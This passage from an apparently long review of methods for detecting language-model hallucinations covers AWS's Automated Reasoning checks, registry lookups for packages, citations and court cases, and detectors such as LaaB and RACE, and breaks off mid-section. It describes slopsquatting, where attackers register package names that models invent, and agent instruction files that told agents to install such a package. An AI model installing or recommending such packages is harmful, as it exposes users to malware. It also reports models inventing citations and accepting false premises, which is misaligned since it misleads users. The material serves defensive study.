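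The verdict depends on how the translation handles "final expense". ARc applies the tax to what the visitor actually spends, $32.125. If the tax applied to the fee of $38.125 instead, the total with credits would be $35.94, and "not enough" would be valid. The solver's arithmetic is right under either reading, but it doesn't establish which one the park intended.

### What soundness measures

AWS's main measure is what An and colleagues call soundness:

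soundness = 1 − (number of false approvals) / (number of all decisions)

A false approval is a "valid" verdict on an answer that isn't valid. Their target is at least 99 per cent soundness. They prefer soundness to precision (the share of approved answers that are valid) because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely a given conversation is to end in a false approval.

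A check that approves nothing makes no false approvals, so its soundness is 100 per cent. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, and they also report recall. Soundness also depends on the base rate of wrong answers. If only 1 per cent of a chatbot's answers are wrong, approving them all unchecked gives a soundness of 99 per cent.

### The test on conditional answers

The main test used ConditionalQA, a dataset of questions about long documents, where answers often hold only under certain conditions. An and colleagues kept 377 valid answers and added 186 items that weren't valid. They made most of these mechanically. Removing the conditions from an answer made it "satisfiable", reversing its yes or no made it "invalid", and merging contradictory answers made it "impossible". Another 14 items were questions that the document couldn't answer. The test therefore counts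 an answer as an error even if it only leaves out a condition, which is stricter than counting only false answers.

They ran each of the 563 items three times, for 1,689 decisions. No one had corrected the rules that ARc extracted from the documents. The positive class is valid answers:

| System | False approvals (of 558) | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Soundness | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
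| ARc, three translations agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 42.4% |
| ARc, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, one verdict | 35 | 400 | 97.9% | 35.4% | 54.6% |
| Language model as judge, three verdicts agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 32.4% | 52.9% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 976 | 93.0% | 86.3% | 83.8% |
| LINC | 1 | 75 | 99.9% | 6.6% | 37.4% |
| Logic-LM | 33 | 210 | 98.0% | 18.6% | 43.5% |

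Only ARc and LINC reached 99 per cent soundness. LINC's was higher, but it couldn't translate the text in 696 of the 1,689 decisions, compared with 5 for ARc. SelfCheckGPT, the sampling method, approved almost six times as many valid answers as ARc and about twelve times as many wrong ones. An and colleagues report only one setting for SelfCheckGPT, so its recall at a stricter threshold is unknown.

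When AWS put the product on general sale in August 2025, it claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), but described no test. On ConditionalQA, ARc detected 14.9 per cent of the correct responses and had an accuracy of 42.4 per cent. Approving every answer would have been 67.0 per cent accurate. ARc's only result close to 99 per cent is its soundness, which is not accuracy in the usual sense.

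An and colleagues defend the low recall by arguing that wrong approvals do much more harm than wrong rejections in regulated industries. Their example is a chatbot that wrongly tells a customer he qualifies for a loan at 0 per cent interest. If ARc doesn't approve an answer, the chatbot can revise it or pass the question to staff, so they say low recall increases deferrals rather than failures.

That defence is fair for a system that approves answers, provided someone can handle the deferrals. In this test, ARc deferred 1,510 of 1,689 answers, or 89 per cent. It did poorly as a hallucination detector, which has to separate bad answers from good ones. Only 36 per cent of the deferred answers were wrong or incomplete, barely more than the 33 per cent in the whole set, so a deferral is almost no evidence that an answer is bad. An "invalid" verdict may be more informative, but these figures combine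 it with every other outcome except "valid".

Another reason for caution is that the altered dataset isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the test. An and colleagues also warn that their mechanical changes may not resemble the errors language models make in practice.

### What the repeated translations add

Requiring three translations to agree is a logical consistency check on the translators. It cut false approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut approvals of valid answers from 317 to 169. Much of the improvement in soundness comes from approving fewer answers. If ARc had withheld the same share of its approvals at random, about 14 of the 27 false ones would have remained.

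Precision gives a better idea of what the logic contributes. With one model call each, precision was 92.2 per cent for ARc, using one translation, and 92.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge. ARc's approvals were therefore no more trustworthy than those of a model that read the document and gave its opinion. With three calls, ARc's precision was 94.4 per cent and the judge's was 92.4 per cent. ARc made 10 errors in 179 approvals and the judge made 30 in 396, too few to rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

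ARc has an advantage that these scores don't measure. Its "valid" and "invalid" verdicts come with the rules behind them, which an auditor can read and check. But it delays each answer by 5 to 15 seconds.

### Correcting the rules by hand

In a case study, An and colleagues compared two sets of rules for the airline Ryanair's refund policy, one straight from the language model and one that people had corrected. The tests were statements from the policy and questions and answers from a language model and three people, 62 in all:

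| | False approvals (of 18) | Valid answers approved (of 44) | Soundness | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected rules | 2 | 11 | 96.8% | 25.0% |
| Corrected rules | 0 | 20 | 100% | 45.5% |

One of the errors came from an exception that appears in a different part of the policy from the general rule. Passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated can't get a refund, but those whom the airline refused to board can. The language model turned these into two separate rules:

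(flightOperated ∧ ¬travelled) → ¬refundEligible

deniedBoarding → refundEligible

If a passenger didn't travel because the airline denied her boarding, the first rule excludes a refund and the second requires one. ARc therefore returned "impossible" for a correct answer, along with the two conflicting rules, so the reviewers could see what to fix. Other problems were in the policy itself. For example, it was unclear whether passengers who flew after a five-hour delay could still claim a refund, and only the airline could settle that.

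The case study suggests that correcting the rules helps, but the evidence is limited. The people correcting them had already seen about two-thirds of the tests and could have used those to find mistakes. ARc approved none of the 18 answers it should have rejected, but with so few answers, the true rate of false approvals could be as high as about 15 per cent.

The corrections took several hours for this one policy, and longer documents produce far more rules. ARc turned a 274-page document into 1,467 rules with 1,968 variables. Reviewers can read the rules in structured English and run automatically generated test cases, but An and colleagues acknowledge that careful inspection is hard when many complex rules interact. In *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, Benjamin Livshits (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, argues that people are the weak point when such systems check computer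 code, because programmers who are used to accepting whatever a model suggests won't carefully settle the cases that a solver can't.

### Revising the answers that fail

A language model can use ARc's explanations to rewrite an answer. In the park example, it could replace "not enough" with "not enough unless you buy 15 credits". An and colleagues tested this on policies from six businesses, after people had corrected the rules. ARc approved 9 per cent of the original answers and 46 per cent after three rounds of revision. How often revision succeeded within five rounds depended on the first verdict:

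| First verdict | Later approved |
|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% |
| No translations | 40.0% |
| Translation ambiguous | 24.6% |
| Impossible | 0% |

Revising an answer works best when ARc has interpreted the answer correctly and found a specific fault. Revision can't fix the problem when the rules lack a needed variable or contradict each other.

The gain was smaller on ConditionalQA, where no one had corrected the rules. ARc approved 10.5 per cent of answers at first and 23.6 per cent after ten rounds of revision. A language model judge rejected about 43 per cent of the answers that ARc had approved by then. This is weak evidence against ARc, because the same kind of judge rejected 68 per cent of valid answers in the main test. Both studies of revision count an answer as fixed when ARc approves it, so they don't establish how many of the new answers were right. The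 best evidence comes from the 14 questions that couldn't be answered from the documents. After revision, ARc approved an answer to only one of them, while the four other methods each approved answers to between 9 and 14.

### Giving the rules to a language model

The extracted rules can also be used without a solver. An and colleagues gave them to a language model acting as judge, either instead of the document or together with it, and compared 1,566 decisions:

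| Material given to the judge | False approvals | Valid answers approved | Soundness | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 26 | 304 | 98.3% | 29.0% |
| Rules | 18 | 259 | 98.9% | 24.7% |
| Document and rules | 37 | 358 | 97.6% | 34.2% |

The judge became more cautious with the rules alone and more lenient with both. Neither version improved soundness and recall together, so the rules changed how readily the judge approved answers but did not clearly make it better at telling good answers from bad ones.

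Rules may help more when people or programs have made them more explicit. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a system for reviewing contracts, reports that a model's accuracy rose from 76.1 to 84.4 per cent when it received a more explicit version of each rule along with the original policy. But most of the contracts complied with the policies, so even a reviewer that never found a problem would have had high accuracy. *VERAFI* (2025) uses rules earlier, placing them in a financial assistant's prompt to guide the answer as the model writes it.

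### What the proof covers

A solver proves that one formula follows from others, and its proof can be valid even if the answer was mistranslated into logic. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the response is accurate, although AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised "verifiable proof" that it is.

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, studied translations that get the expected verdict with the wrong formula. In one example, replacing ">" with "<" changed the meaning of a formula but not the solver's verdict. Of the 950 language-model translations in their test set, all of which ran, 260 got the same verdict as a reference translation but weren't logically equivalent to it. Some of these may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous text, since each was compared with only one reference. Four of the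 researchers also worked on the ARc paper, so the criticism is not independent.

Agreement between translations helps to find such errors. A vote among five samples had an AUROC of 0.863 at separating the equivalent translations from the others, and a model that Singh and colleagues trained for the purpose reached 0.961. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate statements from two Texas legal codes into logic, back into English and into logic again, then test whether the two formulas are equivalent. A similar round-trip check had an AUROC of 0.578 on part of Singh and colleagues' data, little better than chance.

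*The cure?* (2025) reports a small trial of the commercial service by tecRacer, an outside consultancy. The test case is an imaginary company that insures homes against mythical creatures and covers at most 50 zombies per incident. In one run, ARc returned "valid" for the claim that the basic policy doesn't cover 51 zombies. In a second run on the same data, it returned "translation ambiguous" for that claim. It returned "invalid" both times for the false claim that the policy does cover them. The trial had too few questions to estimate an error rate, but it shows that a solver doesn't make the whole system predictable.

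Another of tecRacer's questions concerned a customer with five vampires and ten zombies in the same place. The company's rules forbid keeping the two together and allow at most four vampires per household. An answer that the basic policy covers them therefore looks plainly wrong, but ARc returned "satisfiable" for it.

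## When is it enough to look up a name?

Looking up a name takes one query, while correcting a set of formal rules can take hours. If an answer recommends software or cites a court case or academic paper, a program can search for the name in a registry. The search can expose an invented name if the registry is complete and stores names in the form the answer uses. Finding the name proves much less, because a model can make a false claim about something real, and anyone can register a software name that a model invented.

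### Existence, details and support

A citation can fail because the work doesn't exist, its details are wrong, or it doesn't support the claim. Suppose a chatbot writes that language models invent names of software packages (ready-made code that programmers install by name) more often when writing Python code than JavaScript code, and cites *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) as evidence.

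| Question | How to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper exist? | Search for the title in a database | Yes |
| Are the details right? | Compare the authors and year with the database record | Yes |
| Does it support the claim? | Read the results | No |

Spracklen and colleagues found the opposite of what the chatbot claimed: on average, 21.3 per cent of package names in JavaScript were invented, compared with 15.8 per cent in Python. The claim may be true of newer models, because Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found a higher rate in Python for all five models he tested. The chatbot's citation is still wrong, and a search for the title would not reveal the error.

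Wrong details are also common. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, in which GPT-4 invented 18 per cent of its citations and made substantive errors, such as a wrong volume or page number, in 24 per cent of the rest. That is about 20 real citations with wrong details for every 18 invented ones, so a lookup that perfectly identified which works exist would have caught fewer than half of the faulty citations. It would also have had to search for the article's title, since the invented citations always named real journals.

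### How often models invent packages

Python programmers install most packages from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use one called npm. Spracklen and colleagues gave programming tasks to 16 models and collected 576,000 code samples. They took package names from any installation commands in the code, and also asked each model which packages the code and the task required. They compared these names with lists of every package in the two registries on 10 January 2024.

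Of 2.23 million names, 19.7 per cent were not on the lists. The average rate of unlisted names was 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate overall, at 3.6 per cent, and DeepSeek 1B had the lowest among open models, at 13.6 per cent.

The researchers chose 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43 per cent of the prompts and never for 39 per cent. A detector that looks for disagreement between samples would tend to miss the names that always recur, but a lookup finds them as easily as any other invented name.

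Spracklen and colleagues also tested whether four models could recognise invented package names by asking "Is [package name] a valid Python package?" GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek detected more than 75 per cent of their own inventions, while CodeLlama called most names valid. Using these judgments to correct the code brought only modest gains. When the models rejected names they judged invalid and tried again, up to five times, DeepSeek's rate of invented names fell from 16.1 to 13.0 per cent and CodeLlama's from 26.3 to 25.5 per cent.

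Churilov, an independent researcher, ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries. These are the percentages of package mentions that were invented:

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 3.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 4.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64 | 2.74 | 4.77 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 4.80 |
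| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95 | 2.67 | 5.02 |

The overall rates are close to those of the commercial models in 2024. The comparison is rough, though, because Churilov took names only from installation commands and import statements (the lines that load a package into a program), while Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models. Churilov did not test coding agents that can search a registry before they answer.

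Churilov concludes that the gap between open and commercial models has disappeared at the frontier, but DeepSeek V3.2 is the only open model in his study. Small open models still invent many names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers eight models and reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7 per cent in Python. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half of its names.

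### When someone registers an invented name

A package lookup exposes an invented name only while the name is missing from the registry. Anyone with an email address can add a package to PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can therefore ask a model many coding questions, collect the names it invents and upload malicious code under one of them. A lookup that would have flagged the model's answer before the upload now passes it, although the advice has become more dangerous. For this reason, Spracklen and colleagues reject simple filtering against a registry as a defence.

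Programmers call the attack slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes an early demonstration by the researcher Bar Lanyado. Models kept recommending a package called "huggingface-cli", which did not exist under that name. Lanyado registered a harmless package under the name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. It isn't clear how many of those downloads came from people following a model's advice.

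Invented names can also spread without a model repeating them. The Hacker News' *Fake Python Spellchecker Packages on PyPI Delivered Hidden Remote Access Trojan* (2026) mentions "react-codeshift", a package name that a model made up in October 2025. The name ended up in 237 GitHub repositories, partly because people copied instruction files for AI agents without checking them. Some of these files included instructions to install the package.

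Registrations still seem rare. Churilov found 2,282 distinct invented names, and people registered 25 of them, or 1.1 per cent, within about six months. At least one of the 25 contained malware. He could not tell how many of the others were attacks, since researchers also register such names to protect them. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed. So lookups still work for almost all invented names, but the exceptions may include the most harmful ones. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' models.

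One way to catch late registrations is to check dates. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as hallucinated if it is missing from the registry or was first registered after the model's training data ended. The date test would catch a name that an attacker registered last week, but it would also flag a sound recommendation of a new package that the model found through a web search.

A date test can't help when the name has long belonged to something else. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends "tabula" when asked for a tool to extract tables from PDF files. PyPI has had a package of that name since at least 2012, but it formats plain-text tables and has nothing to do with PDFs. The right package is "tabula-py". To catch this error, a program would have to compare the package's description with the task.

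### Real packages that fail a lookup

A lookup can also raise false alarms, often because a package has more than one name. Programmers install the image-processing package "opencv-python" under that name but import it as "cv2". A program that searches PyPI for every imported name may therefore flag a real package as invented.

Churilov made this mistake in earlier versions of his study, which also relied on outdated lists of packages. When he corrected the method, the number of invented mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 1,394 to 1,098:

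| Reason for the correction | Mentions removed |
|---|---|
| Correct import name of a real package | 189 |
| Package already existed when the model named it | 51 |
| Text that no registry would accept as a name | 44 |
| Status unclear | 11 |
| Spelling variant of a real package | 1 |

At least 241 of the original 1,394 flags, or 17 per cent, were thus false alarms about real packages. Python's standard library can cause similar false alarms because its modules come with the language, so programmers import them without installing them. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, counting these modules as invented packages would have raised the average hallucination rate in Python from 24.7 to 32.3 per cent.

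A table that matches import names to package names removes many of these errors, but it has to work with any other checks. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a detector that looks up each name on PyPI. If the name is missing, the detector checks a table of 24 known import names. If the name is there, a classifier flags the package if it looks suspicious, based mainly on how many maintainers it has and whether it has a GitHub page.

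The detector flagged 179 names, counting repeats, and 90 of them were on PyPI. The name "pil" accounts for 36 of those 90 flags. Programmers who install the widely used package Pillow load it by writing "import PIL", but because "pil" is on PyPI, the detector never checked its table of import names. Some of the 36 flags were therefore probably false alarms about correct code. The figures don't establish Raj and Sahu's conclusion that about half of the invented recommendations were lookalikes that a simple lookup would have missed.

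### Asking the model who wrote a paper

For academic references, one line of research has tried to do without a registry. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, borrowed an idea from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and compare their accounts. Their method combines a consistency check with a question specific to academic papers:

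1. The model suggests titles of existing works on a topic in computer science.
2. In three separate sessions, the model names the authors of one of those titles.
3. The model compares the lists of authors in pairs and estimates how much they overlap, from 0 to 100 per cent.
4. The average overlap is the score, and a low score suggests that the title is invented.

If two sessions produce the same authors and the third produces entirely different ones, the three pairwise overlaps are 100, 0 and 0 per cent, and the score is 33 per cent. The researchers compared this method with asking directly, ten times, whether the work exists.

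Each model suggested 1,000 titles. The researchers counted a title as invented if a Bing search for the exact wording found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8 per cent of its titles and Llama 2 13B invented 76.7 per cent. These rates are now mainly of historical interest.

Asking GPT-4 who wrote a work was no better than asking it directly whether the work existed, with an AUROC of 0.878 compared with 0.887 for the best direct question. For ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, the question about authors beat every direct question. Averaging the scores from both kinds of question gave the best results for every model, but none of the methods worked well on the smallest version of Llama 2.

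The method fails when an invented title suggests a particular author. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. Because the answers agreed, the invented book passed the check. A real paper can also fail the check if the model remembers its title but not its authors. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that searching a publication index would be more accurate if the only aim were detection.

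### Checking references against databases

Several tools now carry out such searches automatically. They extract each reference from a document and compare its title, authors and other details with records in databases such as Crossref and Semantic Scholar. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. By hand, they had confirmed 71 references as real and classified 33 as invented or otherwise faulty, for example because of a wrong author. Faulty references are the positive class:

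| Tool | Faulty references flagged (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

The false-alarm rate ranges from 28 per cent for HalluCiteChecker to 75 per cent for HalRef. Flagging references at random would have given a precision of 32 per cent, so HalRef's flags were no better than chance in this test. HalRef is designed for papers in a format common in computational linguistics, which may partly explain its result. Badalova and Mayr attribute the tools' mistakes to errors in extracting references from PDFs, differences in formatting, and gaps in the databases.

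The sample is small, but false-alarm rates close to these would be a serious problem in ordinary use, where invented references are much rarer. Badalova and Mayr cite an estimate by Zhao and colleagues that in 2025, 0.39 per cent of references in papers on the preprint server arXiv were invented. At that rate, 10,000 references would include about 39 invented ones. With the recall and false-alarm rate from the table, Hallucinator would flag about 34 of those and more than 3,900 real references, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

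Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the total number of invented references instead of judging each one. They measured how many titles had no match in the databases before language models became common, and treated the later increase as a sign of invention. This method corrects for real papers that the databases have always lacked, as long as coverage hasn't changed, but it can't identify which references are invented.

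Researchers still need to search by hand to judge individual references. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, an automatic search found no matching title for 239 of 904 references. The researchers counted a reference as invented only if repeated manual searches found no valid record and it contained information that was verifiably made up. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) similarly advises people who assess dissertations to send a reference that fails a check to manual review rather than reject it automatically.

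Checking the details of a citation can catch errors that a search for one name or number would miss. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool tested on 100 invented citations from papers at a major AI conference. Some used a real arXiv number that belonged to an unrelated paper, and others combined parts of several real references. A program that looked up only the arXiv number would have accepted the citations with real numbers. But the test included no genuine references, so a tool that flagged everything would have scored 100 per cent, and the test couldn't measure the false-alarm rate.

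Stricter checks on details can also reject correct references. *We Have a Package for You!* first appeared as a preprint in 2024, and Spracklen and colleagues presented it at a security conference in 2025. A reference can correctly give either year, but a program that checks it against the record of the other version will find a mismatch.

### Court cases

The distinction between existence and content matters just as much in law. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) questioned GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 about a random sample of real cases from all three levels of the US federal courts. The simplest questions asked whether a case exists. Harder ones asked what the court had decided, or how the case related to another as a precedent. The researchers generally set the temperature to 0, so random word choices can't explain most of the errors.

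The four models hallucinated between 58 per cent (GPT-4) and 88 per cent (Llama 2) of the time. These rates combine simple and hard questions, so they don't measure how often a model would invent a case. The models are also old now. They did better on newer and better-known cases and on more prominent courts, so an existence lookup is probably most useful for obscure cases, provided the register includes them.

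Dahl and colleagues also found that the models often accepted false assumptions in a question and were poor at judging how certain they should be. This is a reason to search a register of cases instead of asking the model whether a case is real, even though three of the four models in the package study recognised most of the package names they had invented.

However, a register can't settle every question about a real case. Dahl and colleagues mention a dissent that ChatGPT attributed to Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage. Both names would pass a lookup because the case is real and Ginsburg took part in it, but she was in the majority and wrote no dissent. A record of each judge's vote would expose that error, but it wouldn't help when a brief cites a real case for a point the ruling doesn't address, as in the earlier *Blackwell v.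 Eskin* example.

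## How much does an added check improve an existing detector?

An added check improves a detector only if it catches hallucinations that the detector misses, and the check's stand-alone score doesn't measure that. Researchers have tested several ways of combining signals. LaaB builds a logical rule into a detector's training, RACE adds checks of a model's reasoning, and a third method merges several scores statistically. The gains are mostly small, and none of these three methods adds a domain knowledge probe.

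### The arithmetic of combining two tests

As a made-up example, suppose a detector catches 70 per cent of hallucinations and wrongly flags 20 per cent of correct answers. An added check, such as a register lookup, catches 30 per cent of hallucinations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of correct answers. The operator can flag an answer if either test flags it, or only if both do.

Suppose also that the tests are independent, so the check is as likely to catch a hallucination that the detector missed as one that it caught. Flagging every answer that fails either test catches 79 per cent of hallucinations, because 0.30 × 0.70 = 21 per cent pass both. It also wrongly flags 21.6 per cent of correct answers, because 0.80 × 0.98 = 78.4 per cent pass both. Flagging only answers that fail both tests catches 0.70 × 0.30 = 21 per cent of hallucinations and wrongly flags 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.4 per cent of correct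 answers.

The result changes if the check catches only hallucinations that the detector has already caught. The last two rows of the table show this case, with false alarms still independent:

| Rule | Hallucinations caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 70% | 20% |
| Check alone | 30% | 2% |
| Either, independent | 79% | 21.6% |
| Both, independent | 21% | 0.4% |
| Either, complete overlap | 70% | 21.6% |
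| Both, complete overlap | 30% | 0.4% |

With complete overlap, flagging on either test is worse than using the detector alone, because the check adds only false alarms. Flagging on both improves, since the detector now confirms everything the check catches. For the "either" rule, the figure that matters is c, the share of the detector's missed hallucinations that the check catches:

combined recall = 0.70 + 0.30 × c

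Here c is 0.30 if the tests are independent and 0 if they overlap completely.

It is optimistic to assume that two tests make independent errors when both rely on the same model. Tan and colleagues found that errors a model repeats in every sample are harder to detect, even with methods that don't compare samples. Looking up a claim in an outside register is more likely to catch errors that the existing detector misses.

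The operator could also catch more hallucinations by lowering the detector's threshold. If the detector's scores for hallucinations and for correct answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, it would catch about 72 per cent of hallucinations at a false-alarm rate of 21.6 per cent. The independent check therefore accounts for about 7 of the 9 points gained.

Combining flags also discards information, since an answer that barely passes a test counts the same as one that passes easily. LaaB, RACE and the statistical method use the underlying scores instead.

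### LaaB: a logical rule in the training

Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, start from the fact that a model's verdict on its own answer is itself an answer, and may be wrong. Suppose a model says that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 and then replies "yes" when asked whether this reflects the facts. Both the answer and the verdict are false. If it had replied "no", the answer would be false and the verdict true. There are four possibilities:

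| Model's verdict on its answer | Is the verdict right? | The answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Factual |
| Yes | No | Hallucinated |
| No | Yes | Hallucinated |
| No | No | Factual |

If the verdict is "yes", the answer and the verdict must be both right or both wrong. If it is "no", exactly one of them must be right.

LaaB trains two small neural networks. The answer detector uses the model's internal signals from when it wrote the answer and estimates the probability p that the answer is hallucinated. The verdict detector uses the signals from when the model gave its verdict and estimates the probability q that the verdict is wrong. If the verdict was "yes", p and q should be equal, and if it was "no", p should equal 1 − q.

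During training, a loss term penalises the gap d between the two values that should be equal. The penalty is d²/2 for gaps up to 0.5 and grows more slowly after that, so a few badly mismatched cases don't dominate. Suppose the verdict is "no", p is 0.4 and q is 0.2. The verdict detector implies that the answer has a 0.8 probability of being hallucinated, so the gap is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.08.

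LaaB then adjusts the penalty so that the detector that is further from the truth has to move more. It multiplies each detector's penalty by

log(1 + (other detector's probability for its true label) / (own probability for its true label))

If the answer in the example is hallucinated, the answer detector gave the truth a probability of 0.4 and the verdict detector gave it 0.8. The multipliers are then ln 3 = 1.10 for the answer detector and ln 1.5 = 0.41 for the verdict detector. Each detector also has the usual loss for mispredicting its own labels, and LaaB rescales the logic term during training to keep it in balance with this loss.

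When LaaB is in use, only the answer detector runs. The model doesn't have to judge its answer, and nothing tests whether the two labels agree, so LaaB is not a consistency check like MetaQA or LogicCheckGPT. A model can't violate LaaB's rule, which is true by definition. The rule is meant to let one detector learn from signals that the other receives.

### What LaaB adds to its base detectors

Mi and colleagues added LaaB to three detectors. SAPLMA uses hidden states, Logits Lens uses the probabilities that each layer gives to the words of the answer, and Lookback Lens uses the model's attention to different parts of the text. The datasets were TriviaQA, NQ-Open (questions that people typed into a search engine), the question-answering part of HaluEval, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. For answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the macro F1 scores, averaged over the four datasets and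 given as percentages, were:

| Base detector | Alone | With LaaB | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 73.93 | 75.20 | 1.27 |
| Logits Lens | 68.15 | 69.96 | 1.81 |
| Lookback Lens | 72.03 | 73.54 | 1.51 |

The average also rose by 0.04 to 1.90 points for every detector on the three other models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Mistral 7B. Across the 48 combinations of detector, model and dataset, LaaB raised macro F1 in 40, lowered it in seven and left it unchanged in one. SAPLMA improved in all 16 of its combinations. The losses include Lookback Lens on MMLU with Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from 72.74 to 70.96, and Logits Lens on MMLU with Llama 3.1 70B, which fell from 62.42 to 60.18.

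Any single small gain could be due to chance, although this many together are unlikely to be. Mi and colleagues give one figure per comparison, with no margin of error. The NQ-Open test set for Llama 3.1 8B has about 650 answers, so a one-point change in accuracy amounts to six or seven answers. SAPLMA's macro F1 on that set rose by only 0.09. The labels also contain some errors, since most were produced automatically and people disagreed with about 4 per cent of a sample of 800.

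Accuracy generally rose more than macro F1, by 3.71 points for Logits Lens with Llama 3.1 8B, for example. Part of that may come from flagging fewer answers. Llama 3.1 70B answered about 86.2 per cent of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so a detector that never flagged anything would have had the same accuracy. SAPLMA's accuracy on those answers was 83.13 per cent alone and 86.22 per cent with LaaB. Its macro F1 also rose, from 71.12 to 73.20, so flagging fewer answers doesn't explain the whole change. An AUROC would have helped to separate better detection from less frequent flagging. The same ambiguity arose when An and colleagues gave extracted rules to a judge model.

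Averaging the two detectors' scores at test time helped little. For SAPLMA on Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the four-dataset mean from 75.20 to 75.75, but for Lookback Lens it lowered the mean from 73.54 to 71.95. It also nearly doubled the computation needed to run the language model. Mi and colleagues conclude that the answer detector has already learned most of what the verdict detector can add. They don't report results for averaging two detectors trained separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the logical rule and how much from having a second set of signals.

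### LaaB on a dataset left out of training

Mi and colleagues also trained each detector on three of the datasets and tested it on the fourth, using Llama 3.1 8B. LaaB improved 10 of the 12 comparisons. The exceptions were Logits Lens on MMLU and Lookback Lens on TriviaQA. The macro F1 scores for SAPLMA were:

| Test dataset | Trained on it, SAPLMA | Trained on it, with LaaB | Left out, SAPLMA | Left out, with LaaB |
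|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.05 | 78.74 | 73.90 | 78.18 |
| MMLU | 69.96 | 71.77 | 56.19 | 59.31 |
| NQ-Open | 73.01 | 73.10 | 65.76 | 68.33 |
| HaluEval | 75.70 | 77.20 | 67.49 | 70.25 |

Leaving the test dataset out of training lowered plain SAPLMA's performance by 8.1 points on average, and LaaB recovered 3.2 of those points. That is more than twice its gain when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Mi and colleagues suggest that a misleading pattern in one dataset is unlikely to appear in both sets of signals, so making the detectors agree makes them less likely to rely on it. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

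LaaB did not make up for a lack of training data from MMLU. SAPLMA with LaaB scored 59.31 on MMLU without MMLU in its training data and 71.77 with it. Flipping a coin for each answer would score about 49. Format may explain some of the drop, because MMLU is multiple choice and the other datasets ask for short written answers.

All four datasets contain general questions. MMLU covers 57 subjects, but each detector gets a single score across all of them. The experiment therefore measures how well detectors transfer between datasets, but it doesn't show whether a detector trained on trivia would work in medicine or law.

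### RACE: checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Reasoning models write out a long reasoning trace before they answer. Several samples can reach the same false answer through different reasoning, and a detector that compares only the answers will miss the disagreement. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked where a multinational company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of its four answers were New York, which was wrong. In one trace the model identified the company as Smith Barney, in another as "Smith & Nance", and in a third as part of the advertising firm Ogilvy.

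Their method, RACE, compares the model's main output with five more samples. A language model with 8 billion parameters first shortens each trace to the steps that lead to the answer. RACE then calculates four scores, and a higher value always means a greater risk of hallucination:

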